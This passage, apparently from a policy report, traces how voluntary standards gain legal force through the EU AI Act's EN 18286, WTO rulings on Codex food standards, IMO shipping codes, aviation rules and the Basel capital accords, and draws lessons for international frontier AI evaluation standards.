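EN 18286 was the first of the high-risk standards to be completed. CEN and CENELEC opened the enquiry on the draft in autumn 2025 and approved the standard in June 2026. Its citation took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. The others were still in development that month, according to an October 2026 update to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), and the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models.

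A private committee's delay in writing standards helped to postpone the European Union's rules on AI. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites this delay, along with the slow creation of national authorities and assessment systems, as a reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected. It moved the start date for uses such as hiring from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The change entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of these rules would have applied. Under the New Approach, companies could in principle have complied without any standards, but legislators were unwilling to make them try.

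In the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), the standards bodies told EU governments that the standards are complex and the first of their kind, that consensus takes time, and that many of the experts who joined had never drafted a standard. More than 300 experts from 24 countries took part in the committee's May 2025 meeting, according to CADE's *European experts convene in Stavanger to harmonise AI standards* (2025). Smith adds that the Commission asked for standards in areas with no established practice to write down, and that the organisations had limited resources and a tight timetable.

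The novelty of AI cannot fully explain the delay, since the revision of Europe's main cement standard has taken more than ten years. Smith describes similar delays in standards for machinery and medical devices, and concludes that standards regularly lag behind the complex EU laws they are meant to support. The AI drafters also had to start from a request based on a proposed law, and the Commission had to revise that request once legislators settled the final text.

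For EN 18286, about 29 months passed between the original request and the enquiry, and about 12 more between the enquiry and citation. Skipping a vote can shorten only the later stage. Most of the delay came earlier, while experts were trying to agree on a draft. Experts drafting frontier evaluation standards would face the same problem, with even less settled practice to draw on.

If the standards bodies fail to deliver adequate standards, the AI Act allows the Commission to write "common specifications" that carry the same presumption of conformity. In February 2026 the Commission said it had no plans to do so and might issue guidance instead, which would help companies understand the rules but would not give them the presumption.

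### The three dates

CEN and CENELEC published EN 18286 in July 2026, and it gained legal force through its citation in October 2026, 41 months after the Commission's request. The duties that the standard helps companies meet do not begin until December 2027. The citation took effect in all 27 member states on the same day, whereas the ASME code spread through American law one state at a time. No major economy outside the EU has yet made EN 18286 binding or unavoidable.

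## Food standards and the World Trade Organization

An EU company that follows a harmonised standard has less to prove to an inspector. Similarly, under WTO law, a country that copies an international standard into its own law has a ready defence if a trading partner complains. Most of the important disputes about this rule concern standards set by the Codex Alimentarius Commission (Codex), where governments agree on rules for food.

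Two United Nations bodies, the Food and Agriculture Organization and the World Health Organization, founded the Codex Alimentarius Commission (Codex) through resolutions in 1961 and 1963. Codex sets limits for additives and pesticide residues, as well as rules for product names, such as which fish can be sold as sardines. It describes its texts as voluntary. Governments had no obligations under a standard unless they formally accepted it. A government that fully accepted a standard promised to stop anyone from selling food under the standard's name if the food did not meet it.

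### From an optional code to a duty on every member

*A Map of the World Trade Organization Law of Domestic Regulation* (Marceau and Trachtman, 2014) traces the change to a weak predecessor, the 1979 Standards Code. Forty-three parties to the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the treaty on which the WTO was later built, signed the code, which urged them to base national rules on international standards. It bound only those who signed. Setting up a tribunal and adopting its report required consensus, so a government accused of breaking the code could block the case against it.

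By the late 1980s negotiators thought the code had failed to stop technical rules from disrupting farm trade. They first planned to strengthen it, but in 1988 they set up a separate group for food safety and animal and plant health. The talks produced two agreements, which every WTO member had to accept when the organisation began work on 1 January 1995. A government that lost a dispute could no longer block the ruling on its own.

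The WTO's Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures (SPS) covers protection against pests, diseases and unsafe food, and names Codex as the source of international food safety standards. The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT) covers other product requirements and names no standards body. A limit on hormone residues in beef therefore falls under the SPS agreement, while a rule about the name on a tin of fish falls under the TBT agreement, even if Codex has a standard for each.

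### What the clauses require

Both agreements tell governments to start from international standards where these exist, and both allow departures.

| What a government does | Food safety (SPS) | Other products (TBT) |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the international standard in full | Article 3.2: tribunals presume that the measure is lawful | Article 2.5: tribunals presume that the measure is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade |
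| Builds on the standard but changes parts of it | Article 3.1: lawful, but without the presumption | Article 2.4: lawful if nothing in the measure contradicts the relevant parts of the standard |
| Sets a stricter rule of its own | Article 3.3: lawful if a risk assessment reasonably supports the rule | Article 2.4: lawful if the standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim |

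The presumption in the TBT agreement is the narrower of the two. It applies only to measures with certain aims, including health, safety, environmental protection and national security, and a complainant can still argue that the measure discriminates against imports. Under Article 2.4, the duty to use international standards also covers standards whose "completion is imminent".

Suppose ISO publishes the helmet test with a drop of 1.5 metres, one country insists on 2 metres, and a country that exports helmets complains under the TBT agreement. The exporting country has to show that the ISO test is relevant, that the importing country did not use it as a basis, and that a 1.5-metre drop would achieve the importing country's aim of protecting its cyclists. The importing country does not have to answer until the exporting country has shown all three. It might then offer evidence that its cyclists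 ride faster. The WTO's judges settled this order of proof in two disputes over European food rules, both times overruling a lower tribunal that had put the burden on Europe.

### Hormones in beef

The European Community banned growth-promoting hormones for cattle in the 1980s and refused imports of meat from treated animals. In July 1995 Codex adopted standards for five of the six hormones in dispute, judging that meat from cattle treated according to good practice was safe. The United States and Canada challenged the ban at the WTO the following year.

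The first tribunal, called a panel, ruled against the ban in August 1997. It reasoned that a measure "based on" a Codex standard must give the same level of protection as the standard, so the Community had to justify any stricter rule as an exception. In January 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body rejected that reading. It held that a law can be based on a standard without conforming to all of it. The panel's reading would have turned Codex recommendations into "binding norms", and the judges found no sign that governments had agreed to this. They called a country's right to choose its own level of protection "autonomous", so the complainants had to make the initial case against the ban.

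The Community still lost, because a stricter rule needs a risk assessment that reasonably supports it. The judges made this condition fairly easy to meet. A government may rely on another country's assessment, or on qualified scientists who disagree with the majority. It need not show that the risk reaches any minimum size, and it may consider how people use a product in practice as well as laboratory results. But the Community's studies covered the cancer risk of hormones in general, not the risk from residues in meat from treated cattle. The Community also appealed to the precautionary principle, the idea that governments may act before the science is certain, but the judges held that it did not override the duty to assess risk. Article 5.7 of the SPS agreement lets a government act provisionally on insufficient evidence if it keeps looking for better evidence, but the Community had not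 relied on that article.

Europe kept the ban, and in 1999 the WTO authorised the United States and Canada to put 100% duties on European goods worth US$116.8 million and C$11.3 million, according to The Cattle Site's *WTO Dispute on Hormone-treated Meat*. In 2003 the EU issued a directive with a new scientific justification, which the two countries did not accept. In 2009 the United States and the EU settled on a larger import quota for beef from untreated cattle. A government with a large market can therefore lose a dispute under these rules, accept the trade penalties and keep its law.

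### Sardines

The sardine dispute concerned a 1989 European regulation that allowed only *Sardina pilchardus*, a fish found in European waters, to be sold in tins as "sardines". Peru cans a Pacific relative, *Sardinops sagax*. A 1978 Codex standard covers *Sardina pilchardus* and 20 other species, and lets canners sell the others as "X sardines", where X is a country, a region, the species or its common name. Peru complained in 2001 that its canners should be able to sell "Peruvian sardines" in Europe.

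Just Food's *WTO confirms illegal nature of EU norms for sardine trade names* reported Europe's objection that only a small number of countries had approved the standard. Europe also argued that an international standard counts only if its drafters adopted it by consensus, and that this one let each country choose between "X sardines" and the fish's common name. In September 2002 the WTO's Appellate Body rejected the argument about consensus, because the TBT agreement also covers documents "not based on consensus". It rejected the argument about names after comparing the English text of the standard, a voluntary document written 24 years earlier, with the French. The absence of a comma in the French made it clear that the common name was one of the four possible values of X, not an alternative to "X sardines".

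Europe argued that its regulation had a "rational relationship" with the standard. The judges required a much closer connection and held that, at a minimum, a rule that contradicts a standard is not based on it. They corrected the panel by placing the burden of proof on Peru, but found that Peru had brought enough evidence that the Codex names would not mislead European shoppers. In 2003 Europe changed its regulation to let canners use the word "sardines" for the other species if they add the scientific name, and Peru accepted this as a settlement. Changing a label was much easier for European governments than admitting hormone-treated beef would have been.

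### Contested votes in Codex

After the sardines ruling, a Codex standard could be used against a country in a trade dispute even if that country had voted against it. Members already had reason to care about the votes. Codex normally works by consensus, but it adopted the hormone standards in 1995 by 33 votes to 29, with seven abstentions, six months after the WTO agreements took effect. In 2012 it adopted residue limits for ractopamine, a feed additive that makes pigs and cattle leaner, by 69 votes to 67. The EU and China, which both ban the additive, voted against the limits and kept their bans.

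Trade law is probably only part of the explanation. Codex members had already voted down the hormone standards in 1991, Europe and the United States would have disagreed about beef under any rules, and industry groups far outnumber consumer groups among Codex observers. But the WTO agreements gave exporting countries a new reason to want a standard adopted, since it would help them in a WTO dispute, and importing countries a new reason to block it.

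### Who can write an international standard

The agreement on technical barriers names no standards body, so judges have to decide which bodies qualify. In a dispute that reached the Appellate Body in 2012, Mexico challenged American conditions for putting a "dolphin-safe" label on tinned tuna. It argued that the United States should have used the definition in the Agreement on the International Dolphin Conservation Program, a regional treaty that both countries had joined.

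The Appellate Body held that an international standardising body must have recognised activities in standardisation and be open to all WTO members. *International Food Standards and WTO Law* (Maidana-Eletti, 2014) divides the second condition into unrestricted membership, automatic accession and openness at every stage of drafting. The dolphin programme admitted new members only by invitation, and existing members had to agree on each invitation. Its definition was therefore not an international standard, and the United States had no duty to use it. Mexico still won that appeal on a separate ground, that the American label rules discriminated against its tuna. The two countries continued to litigate over the revised rules until 2018.

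### A floor or a ceiling

Lawyers disagree about how far this makes voluntary standards binding. Howse (2006), in *A New Device for Creating International Legal Normativity*, argues that Article 2.4 turns many voluntary texts, some written by private bodies, into international legal obligations. Others describe the same process as the "hardening" of standards. The sardines case fits this view well, since Europe had to rewrite a law because it contradicted a text Europe had never promised to follow.

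Fontanelli (2011), in *ISO and Codex Standards and International Trade Law*, objects that WTO tribunals treat Codex standards as a ceiling above which a government has to justify itself, although Codex wrote them as a minimum that all food should meet. In the helmet example, the country that insists on a 2-metre drop may have to defend its rule before a tribunal. A country that accepts helmets after a 1-metre drop, or has no test at all, makes it easier for foreign manufacturers to sell there, so no exporting country has a reason to sue. Some scholars answer that members "shall" use international standards as a basis, which on its face rules out weaker laws as well as stricter ones. Fontanelli accepts that this reading is possible but thinks it makes little practical difference, because a country challenging a weak law would be asking a trade tribunal for more restrictions on trade.

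The evidence favours Fontanelli on the direction of the pressure, as both European rules were stricter than Codex. Its strength is harder to judge, because Maidana-Eletti counted only four disputes involving Article 2.4 by 2014, and governments that change a law to avoid a complaint rarely announce it. Fontanelli cites reports that Japan relaxed its pesticide limits to avoid a case by the United States or New Zealand, but calls them allegations.

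### Would the route work for AI evaluations?

If ISO or a similar body published a standard for safety evaluations, Article 2.4 of the WTO agreement on technical barriers to trade would seem to oblige all members to base their own rules on it. Article 5.4 applies the same duty to testing procedures. But the agreement excludes services, and most people use a frontier model as a service. When a customer in Brazil sends a question to a data centre in another country and gets an answer back, no product crosses the border. The agreement would more clearly cover a car or a medical device with a model inside it. Whether a model that customers download and run themselves counts as a good is unsettled. Many of the duties in frontier safety frameworks, such as setting thresholds before training, also concern how a company manages itself and only indirectly the product it sells.

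Another WTO treaty, the General Agreement on Trade in Services, gives international standards a much smaller role. Tribunals consider them when judging a country's technical requirements for services, but only if the country already applies them and has agreed to open the sector in question. The rule would therefore put little pressure on a government to adopt an international standard for AI evaluations.

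Governments could also plead national security. The agreement on technical barriers lists it as a legitimate aim of regulation and as a reason for not using an international testing guide. The main trade treaties go further and let a member take action that "it considers necessary" for its essential security interests in certain circumstances, such as an international emergency. Panels have held since 2019 that they may check whether those circumstances exist, but the United States rejects this position. Tests of whether a model helps people make biological weapons or break into computer networks are close to the core of what governments call security, although a peacetime licensing rule for chatbots might not meet the treaties' conditions.

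Enforcement is weaker than it was in the sardines case. The United States blocked new appointments to the Appellate Body, which has had too few members to hear cases since December 2019. A government that loses before a panel can now keep the ruling from taking legal effect by appealing it, much as the loser could block a case under the 1979 code. The United States did this after panels ruled in 2022 against its steel and aluminium tariffs, which it had defended on security grounds. Some members, including the EU and China, have agreed to use arbitration among themselves instead, but the United States has not joined.

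Even in a fully working system, if an early standard required little effort to draw out a model's abilities, a country that demanded more thorough tests would have to be ready to defend them, while a country that demanded none would face no pressure. The stricter country would have a reasonable defence if newer attack methods had made the standard ineffective. Under the tuna ruling, a text that a few governments wrote in an invitation-only group would probably not count as an international standard.

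### The three dates

Codex dates from 1963, but its standards first gained force in trade law 32 years later, on 1 January 1995. They applied to the big food traders of the time almost at once, though the SPS agreement let developing countries delay many of their obligations for two years and the least developed for five, and China joined the WTO in December 2001. Governments must start from the standard or justify departing from it, which is a much weaker requirement than a state law that makes the boiler code compulsory.

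Individual standards took very different lengths of time to gain legal weight. The sardine standard was 17 years old when the WTO agreements took effect, and Europe changed its law eight years after that. The hormone standards had legal weight as soon as Codex adopted them in July 1995, because the treaty that gave them force was already in place.

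## Shipping codes made mandatory by treaty amendment

A government can depart from a Codex standard if it is ready to justify doing so at the WTO. The main treaty on ship safety is stricter. When members add a code to the treaty, it becomes binding on a single date for almost every country with a merchant fleet, including those that did not vote.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), a United Nations agency, manages the 1974 International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) and writes the codes. Its code on dangerous goods was a recommendation for 38 years. Its code on port security became binding less than 19 months after governments adopted it. Its code on how shipping companies manage safety became binding almost nine years after the first guidelines.

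### Counting silence as consent

An amendment to the previous version of SOLAS, from 1960, took effect only if two thirds of the parties formally accepted it. Governments adopted amendments in six different years between 1966 and 1973, but none received enough acceptances, according to IMO's *Conventions*. A government could hold up an amendment it had no objection to by failing to send in its acceptance. IMO's members eventually had to write a new convention to bring the changes into effect.

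The 1974 convention introduced tacit acceptance, which treats silence as agreement. Article VIII, which i-law's *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions* reproduces, lays down the steps:

1. A government proposes an amendment, and IMO circulates it at least six months before the debate.
2. IMO's Maritime Safety Committee, where every party to SOLAS may vote, adopts the amendment by two thirds of those present and voting. At least a third of the parties must be present.
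3. The parties have two years to object, unless the committee sets a different period, which cannot be shorter than one year.
4. The amendment fails if more than a third of the parties object, or if the objectors' fleets make up at least half of the world's merchant tonnage.
5. Otherwise it enters into force six months after the objection period ends, for every party that has not objected.

An amendment therefore takes at least about 18 months to go from adoption to legal force. If the treaty had 150 parties, 51 would have to object to stop an amendment. The tonnage test gives extra weight to the few countries with very large ship registers, such as Panama and Liberia.

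A government that objects in time is not bound, but other countries no longer have to accept its ships' certificates on that subject. A government that only needs more time can exempt itself for up to a year, and other countries must still accept its certificates. The fast procedure covers only the technical rules. Changes to the treaty's articles, or to its general chapter on surveys and certificates, still need formal acceptance by two thirds of the parties.

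IMO's *Resolution MSC.123(75)* (2002) sets out the timetable for making the dangerous goods code mandatory. The proposal had to be circulated by late November 2001. The Maritime Safety Committee adopted it on 24 May 2002 and gave governments until 1 July 2003 to object. Too few objected to block it, and the code became binding on 1 January 2004, 19 months after the vote. Governments that had never reviewed the amendment had the same duties as those that had studied it.

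### Why one code waited four decades

The dangerous goods code specifies how to pack, label and stow hazardous cargo, and which substances to keep apart. A 1960 conference asked for it, drafting began in January 1961, and IMO adopted it in 1965, according to the UN Atlas of the Oceans' *Transport of Dangerous Goods*. Many of the big shipping countries wrote it into their laws, but others did not.

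Until the new SOLAS entered into force in May 1980, IMO had no workable way to make the code binding everywhere. Procedure cannot explain why governments then took another 22 years to make it mandatory. They amended the SOLAS chapter on dangerous goods several times between 1981 and 1994 but left the code as a recommendation. Demand for a binding code was probably weak, since many of the countries that mattered most already applied it at home.

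The push for a safety management code began in March 1987, when the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 of the 539 people on board, according to Vandenborn (2018), a captain writing for a marine insurer. The public inquiry found the company "infected with the disease of sloppiness" from top to bottom, as quoted in *What next as the International Safety Management Code turns 20?* from IIMS, a professional body for marine surveyors. IMO issued guidelines in 1989, revised them in 1991 and turned them into a code in November 1993. The resolution adopting the code urged governments to apply it nationally without waiting for the treaty.

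A SOLAS conference made the ISM Code mandatory in May 1994, with effect from 1 July 1998. The procedure did not require such a long wait, since safety rules for high-speed craft adopted at the same conference took effect on 1 January 1996, according to a table on the Icelandic government's site island.is. The extra time was probably because companies had to build a management system and have it audited. Many ordinary cargo ships had until 2002. The insurer Skuld's *ISM compliance for tanker vessels* (2015) lists the sinking of the ferry *Estonia* among the code's causes, but the ferry sank in September 1994, four months after the conference.

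Under the International Safety Management (ISM) Code, each company writes its own safety management system, and auditors certify the company and each of its ships. A frontier safety framework is a similar kind of document, except that no treaty specifies what it must contain and no outside auditor has to certify it. Unlike the WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade, SOLAS, the treaty that makes the ISM Code mandatory, regulates how a company runs itself.

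The port security code became mandatory fastest. IMO's Assembly ordered a review of its anti-terrorism measures on 20 November 2001, ten weeks after the attacks of 11 September, and a conference adopted the new code on 12 December 2002. IMO's *Conference resolution 1 and related amendments to the 1974 SOLAS Convention* (2002) set the objection period to end on 1 January 2004, within weeks of the earliest date legally allowed, and the code entered into force in July 2004. The United States had passed its own port security law in November 2002, which gave its trading partners a further reason to want a common text.

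The dangerous goods and port security codes took almost the same time to become binding after governments voted, but the wait before the vote was about 37 years for the dangerous goods code and 13 months for the port security code.

### Keeping a binding code up to date

SOLAS refers to the dangerous goods code "as may be amended", on condition that each amendment goes through tacit acceptance. The governments bound by the code therefore also control its revisions, which avoids the choice between fixed and "as amended" references that American states face with the boiler code. IMO updates the dangerous goods code every two years to follow United Nations recommendations covering all forms of transport. A change in those recommendations takes about two years to reach the rules for ships, according to PCFC, a Dubai ports authority.

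The port security code allows its detailed guidance to be revised more quickly than its binding rules. Part A is mandatory and changes only by tacit acceptance, while Part B is guidance that companies must take into account and that the Maritime Safety Committee can revise under its ordinary rules. A treaty on frontier AI could be divided the same way, with a binding duty to evaluate models and separate guidance on elicitation and tools. But the guidance would not strictly bind anyone, even though most of an evaluation's rigour would depend on it.

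IMO deliberately began with a voluntary code for ships that sail with little or no crew, adopting it in 2026 after nearly a decade of talks and trials. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships*, governments will gather experience with the voluntary code, begin drafting a mandatory one in 2028, adopt it by July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. The move from voluntary to binding rules would take about six years, for a new technology in a field that already has a treaty.

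### Certificates, ports and insurers

IMO cannot enforce its codes. The flag state, the country where a ship is registered, certifies that the ship complies and punishes violations. Many flag states delegate the required surveys to classification societies, private organisations that set construction rules and inspect ships. Insurers usually require a ship to hold valid certificates and to stay with a recognised society, so an owner who neglects the codes can lose cover.

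Ports provide a second check. If a ship's condition clearly does not match its certificates, SOLAS requires the inspector to ensure that it "shall not sail until it can proceed to sea without danger". Groups of port authorities share their results and inspect ships with poor records more often. The *Annual Report on Port State Control in the Asia-Pacific Region 2025*, from the 22-member Tokyo MOU, counts 35,546 inspections, covering about two thirds of the ships that visited the region. Inspectors detained ships in 1,255 of these inspections, or 3.53%. The Paris MoU, which covers Europe and the North Atlantic, made 16,474 inspections and 688 detentions, according to IIMS's *Rising detention rates and recurring areas of concern*. That is a detention rate of 4.18%. The Paris MoU also banned 19 ships from its ports (Paris MoU, 2026).

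Detention is expensive for a ship's owner, but how often ships are detained depends heavily on the inspectors. In the Tokyo figures, China detained ships in 7% of its inspections and accounted for more than half of all detentions, while Viet Nam detained three ships in 3,076 inspections. Singapore had the highest rate, 8.5%, but it inspected only 3% of visiting ships, mostly those already rated high risk.

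Inspection results also differ across the three codes. Safety management failures made up only 1.5% of the deficiencies found in the Tokyo region, but they were the second most common kind serious enough to justify detention, after faulty fire-extinguishing systems. Security problems led to only 19 detentions. Only 284 of some 90,000 deficiencies involved dangerous goods, but this is weak evidence that shippers comply, because inspectors can check papers and stowage much more easily than the inside of a sealed container.

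### Flags of choice and false flags

Shipowners can choose their flag, and many countries run open registries, which accept foreign-owned ships. A registry that earns fees from owners has a motive to be lenient, but not all open registries are lax. Liberia and the Marshall Islands, two of the largest, had detention rates of 2.6% and 2.4% in the Tokyo region, below the average. Panama's rate was 4.5%. Some much smaller registries had far higher rates, including Togo at 21% and Gambia at 32%, though Gambia's figure is based on only 53 inspections.

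Owners also choose among classification societies. Ships certified by DNV, a large Norwegian society, were detained in 2.3% of inspections, against 15.6% for the much smaller International Register of Shipping. Part of that gap comes from differences in the ships each society takes on, and the Tokyo inspectors held the societies responsible for only a minority of the detentions.

International law requires a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag, but no binding treaty governs registration itself, as IMO's *Registration of ships and fraudulent registration matters* explains. Some owners now skip registration and fly false flags. IMO counted 529 such ships in the year to April 2026, and nearly 40 countries had their flags misused, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Passes Major Reform of Ship Registration Process* (2026). Of those ships, 356 belonged to no classification society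 (Marine Insight's *IMO Identifies 529 False-Flagged Ships Ahead Of Key Legal Sub-Committee Meeting*). Sanctions evasion drives much of this. The maritime analytics firm Windward linked 88% of the tankers with fraudulent flags in early 2026 to Western sanctions (Riviera's *New guidelines on ship registration aim to cut fraudulent registration* (2026)). IMO's response so far, the *Guidelines on the Registration of Ships* (2026), is voluntary.

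Port inspection compensates for weak enforcement by flag states because a ship has to come into port to earn money. A frontier model can serve customers abroad from a data centre that no foreign inspector visits, so a government would need another point of control, such as access to its market.

### How aviation lets countries opt out

Civil aviation relies on that kind of control. Its treaty, the Chicago Convention of 1944, created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), whose council adopts standards by a two-thirds vote. A standard takes effect unless a majority of member states disapprove. But under Article 38, a government that finds a standard impracticable can keep its own rule if it immediately notifies ICAO of the difference.

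This makes aviation standards legally easier to opt out of than a SOLAS code, which a government must reject before a deadline, but governments that fall short risk losing business. ICAO audits how well each country supervises its airlines, and countries need not recognise certificates issued under rules below ICAO's minimum standards. The United States rates foreign regulators against those standards. It downgraded Mexico in May 2021, and Mexican airlines could not add flights to the United States until it restored the rating in September 2023. The EU bans unsafe airlines from its airspace.

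Some 2026 proposals for an international agreement on frontier AI testing are modeled on aviation. Such an agreement would need an equivalent of landing rights, controlled by countries whose markets developers depend on.

### A treaty has to exist first

All three shipping codes became binding through a treaty that governments had already ratified. No such treaty covers frontier AI safety evaluations, and negotiating one could take longer than any of the steps in Article VIII. SOLAS, a revision of an existing convention, took five and a half years to enter into force after its adoption in November 1974. A United Nations convention on ship registration, adopted in 1986, has never entered into force. It requires 40 countries with a quarter of the world's tonnage, and only 15 had joined by March 2020.

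Even with a treaty in place, governments must first agree to adopt an amendment. IMO's pollution treaty also uses tacit acceptance, and in April 2025 members approved a draft that would limit emissions from ships' fuel and put a price on them. A group led by the United States and Saudi Arabia blocked its formal adoption that October (Carbon Brief, *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations*, 2026). In December 2026 members again held no vote on the draft and agreed on the outline of a weaker text, which would enter into force in 2029, two years later than first planned (Gao, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*, 2026). Tacit acceptance stops indifferent governments from delaying a rule, but it does little when determined opponents can prevent the vote to adopt it.

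### The three dates

| Code | Publication | First legal force | Cross-border reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous goods | 1965 | 1 January 2004 under SOLAS, earlier in some national laws | 1 January 2004 |
| Safety management | October 1989, as guidelines | 1 July 1998 under SOLAS, 1996 for ferries using EU ports | 1 July 1998, and 1 July 2002 for the remaining cargo ships |
| Port security | 12 December 2002 | 1 July 2004 | 1 July 2004 |

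The port security dates exclude IMO's voluntary advice on attacks against ships, which it had issued since the 1980s. Counting from that advice would make the interval nearly two decades instead of under two years, although the 2002 code went much further and covered ports as well as ships.

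## Bank capital and tax reporting: rules spread by a few governments

Financial regulators have spread rules almost worldwide without a treaty like SOLAS. In July 1988 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and bank regulators from 12 countries, agreed how much capital international banks should hold. The committee's decisions have no legal force under its charter, but its members were applying the rule by 1993, and most other countries with international banks adopted it too.

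The United States spread its rules on tax reporting without a committee. In 2010 Congress threatened foreign banks with a 30% tax on their American income unless they reported their American customers. By 2018 about 100 governments were sending each other data on taxpayers' foreign accounts, under a standard modelled on the American law.

### One ratio for twelve countries

A bank's capital is mainly the money its shareholders have put in and the profits it has kept. Losses reduce capital first, so a bank with more of it can lose more before its depositors are at risk. By the early 1980s, the big international banks had been lending more and more while holding little capital. Any government that made its banks hold more put them at a disadvantage to foreign rivals, above all Japanese banks, which could lend cheaply because they held so little.

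The central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a club of rich countries, had set up the Basel Committee after banks failed in West Germany and New York in 1974. Its talks on a common capital ratio made little progress until January 1987, when American and British regulators announced a joint standard of their own. Japanese and continental European banks operating in New York and London then faced the prospect of having to meet a standard their governments had not helped write. The committee published its own proposal that December and the final agreement seven months later.

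The Basel Committee's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988), usually called the Basel accord, set the minimum at 8% of a bank's risk-weighted assets. To find that figure, the bank multiplies each asset by one of five weights, from 0% for the safest to 100%. A bank with $500 million of assets might make this calculation:

| Asset | Amount ($m) | Weight | Risk-weighted amount ($m) |
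|---|---|---|---|
| Bonds of rich countries' governments | 170 | 0% | 0 |
| Short-term loans to other banks | 50 | 20% | 10 |
| Home mortgages | 180 | 50% | 90 |
| Loans to companies | 100 | 100% | 100 |
| Total | 500 | | 200 |

The bank needs capital of 8% of $200 million, or $16 million, and at least half must be "core" capital (shareholders' equity and disclosed reserves). If it has only $14 million, its ratio is 7%. To reach 8%, it can raise another $2 million, or it can swap $25 million of company loans for government bonds, which cuts its risk-weighted assets to $175 million without shrinking the bank.

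A supervisor could check that sum from accounts it already collected, and the whole accord was about 30 pages long. But the simple rules gave a loan to a start-up the same weight as a loan to the country's largest manufacturer. Only promises to lend for more than a year counted towards the total, so banks began to sell credit lines that lasted 364 days.

The members also made some allowances for each other. Banks could count 45% of the unrealised gains on shares they owned as supplementary capital, which helped Japanese banks because they had large shareholdings. When the Tokyo stock market fell in 1990, those banks lost part of their capital.

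Each country decided how to apply the accord, and the committee noted that some could do so without legislation. American regulators issued their rules in January 1989. The European Community adopted the 8% ratio in a directive that December and applied it to its banks generally, although the committee had intended it for international banks. The accord set an interim ratio of 7.25% for the end of 1990 and required the full 8% by the end of 1992. In September 1993 the Basel Committee confirmed that the Group of Ten's banks with substantial international business were meeting the minimum.

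### Beyond the committee

The committee had sent the accord to supervisors everywhere and encouraged them to adopt it. By its own account, virtually all countries with active international banks eventually did. A more precise count is hard to find. *International banking regulation* counts more than 100 jurisdictions for the accord's successor, Basel II, which the committee adopted in 2004. But it relies on a document from 2005, when most of those countries could only have been planning to adopt Basel II.

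Some of the pressure came from markets. Once the largest banks published ratios that lenders and rating agencies could compare, a bank without one had to explain why or pay more to borrow. Host countries also applied pressure. After the collapse of the Bank of Credit and Commerce International, which had escaped effective supervision everywhere, Congress passed a law in 1991 requiring the Federal Reserve to examine how a foreign bank's home country supervised it before letting the bank open a branch. Governments that wanted their banks in New York therefore had a reason to supervise them in a way that American regulators would recognise.

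The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank later took up the standard. In 1997 the Basel Committee published core principles for supervisors, under which international banks' capital requirements should be no lower than the accord's. From 1999 the IMF and the World Bank assessed countries' financial systems partly against those principles. Countries could decline an assessment, but those borrowing in a crisis had less choice. South Korea's rescue programme of December 1997 called for a timetable for its banks to reach the Basel ratio.

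It is hard to say how much of the spread came from this pressure, because many governments had suffered banking crises and wanted stronger banks anyway. A country could also adopt the rule on paper while its banks fell short of it. If $10 million of the company loans in the table will never be repaid, but the local regulator lets the bank carry them at full value, the bank reports a ratio of 8%. Its real capital is $6 million and its real ratio about 3%. The committee had warned in 1988 that much depends on how banks set money aside for bad loans, which the accord did not standardise. A government could just as easily copy a pass mark for an AI safety evaluation without having staff who could tell whether the tester had tried hard to draw out the model's abilities.

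### Peer review without a treaty

Since 2012, teams of regulators from other member countries have compared each member's rules with the Basel text, and the committee has published a grade. By 2016 the committee had reviewed every member's main capital rules. It then moved on to rules on liquidity (a bank's ability to meet withdrawals) and on large exposures to a single borrower.

Peer review without penalties changed some members' rules but not others'. Several members amended their rules during their reviews, which earned them a better grade. In December 2014 the reviewers graded the European Union "materially non-compliant", the second lowest of four grades, and the EU kept most of the provisions they had criticised. The United States got "largely compliant". Embarrassment seems to work best on governments that have little at stake in the disputed rule or that need to reassure foreign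 investors.

The reviews are also slow. According to the Basel Committee, the next round began in 2025 and will produce its last reports in the second quarter of 2030, more than seven years after the rules under review were due to take effect.

### The stalling of Basel III

Those rules are the last part of Basel III, the committee's response to the financial crisis of 2008. The committee published the first part in December 2010 and most of the last part in December 2017. By then large banks were using their own statistical models to estimate the risk of their assets, and banks with similar portfolios could report very different capital ratios. Under the 2017 text, a bank's own models may not bring its risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of what the standard method gives. Members were to apply it from January 2022, a date postponed during the pandemic to January 2023.

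In December 2026 the three largest Western financial centres were at different stages.

| Jurisdiction | Most of the final rules | Rules on trading losses ("market risk") |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | In force since 1 January 2025 | Due on 1 January 2027, with three years of relief |
| United Kingdom | Due on 1 January 2027 | Due on 1 January 2027, but a year later for banks' own models |
| United States | Proposed in March 2026, not yet final | Proposed in March 2026, not yet final |

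Each government has been watching the others. The Council of the EU attributes the EU's two postponements of the market risk rules to a lack of progress elsewhere. The second postponement used up the European Commission's power to delay, so in June 2026 the Commission adopted a multiplier that temporarily offsets the extra capital the new rules would require of some banks. *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules* justifies this by the need for a level playing field with foreign banks, and Parliament and the Council had up to six months to object. Britain put off its start date in January 2025. *PS1/26* (2026), the final rules from Britain's bank regulator, the Prudential Regulation Authority, gives uncertainty about other countries' timing, competitiveness and growth as reasons for the delay.

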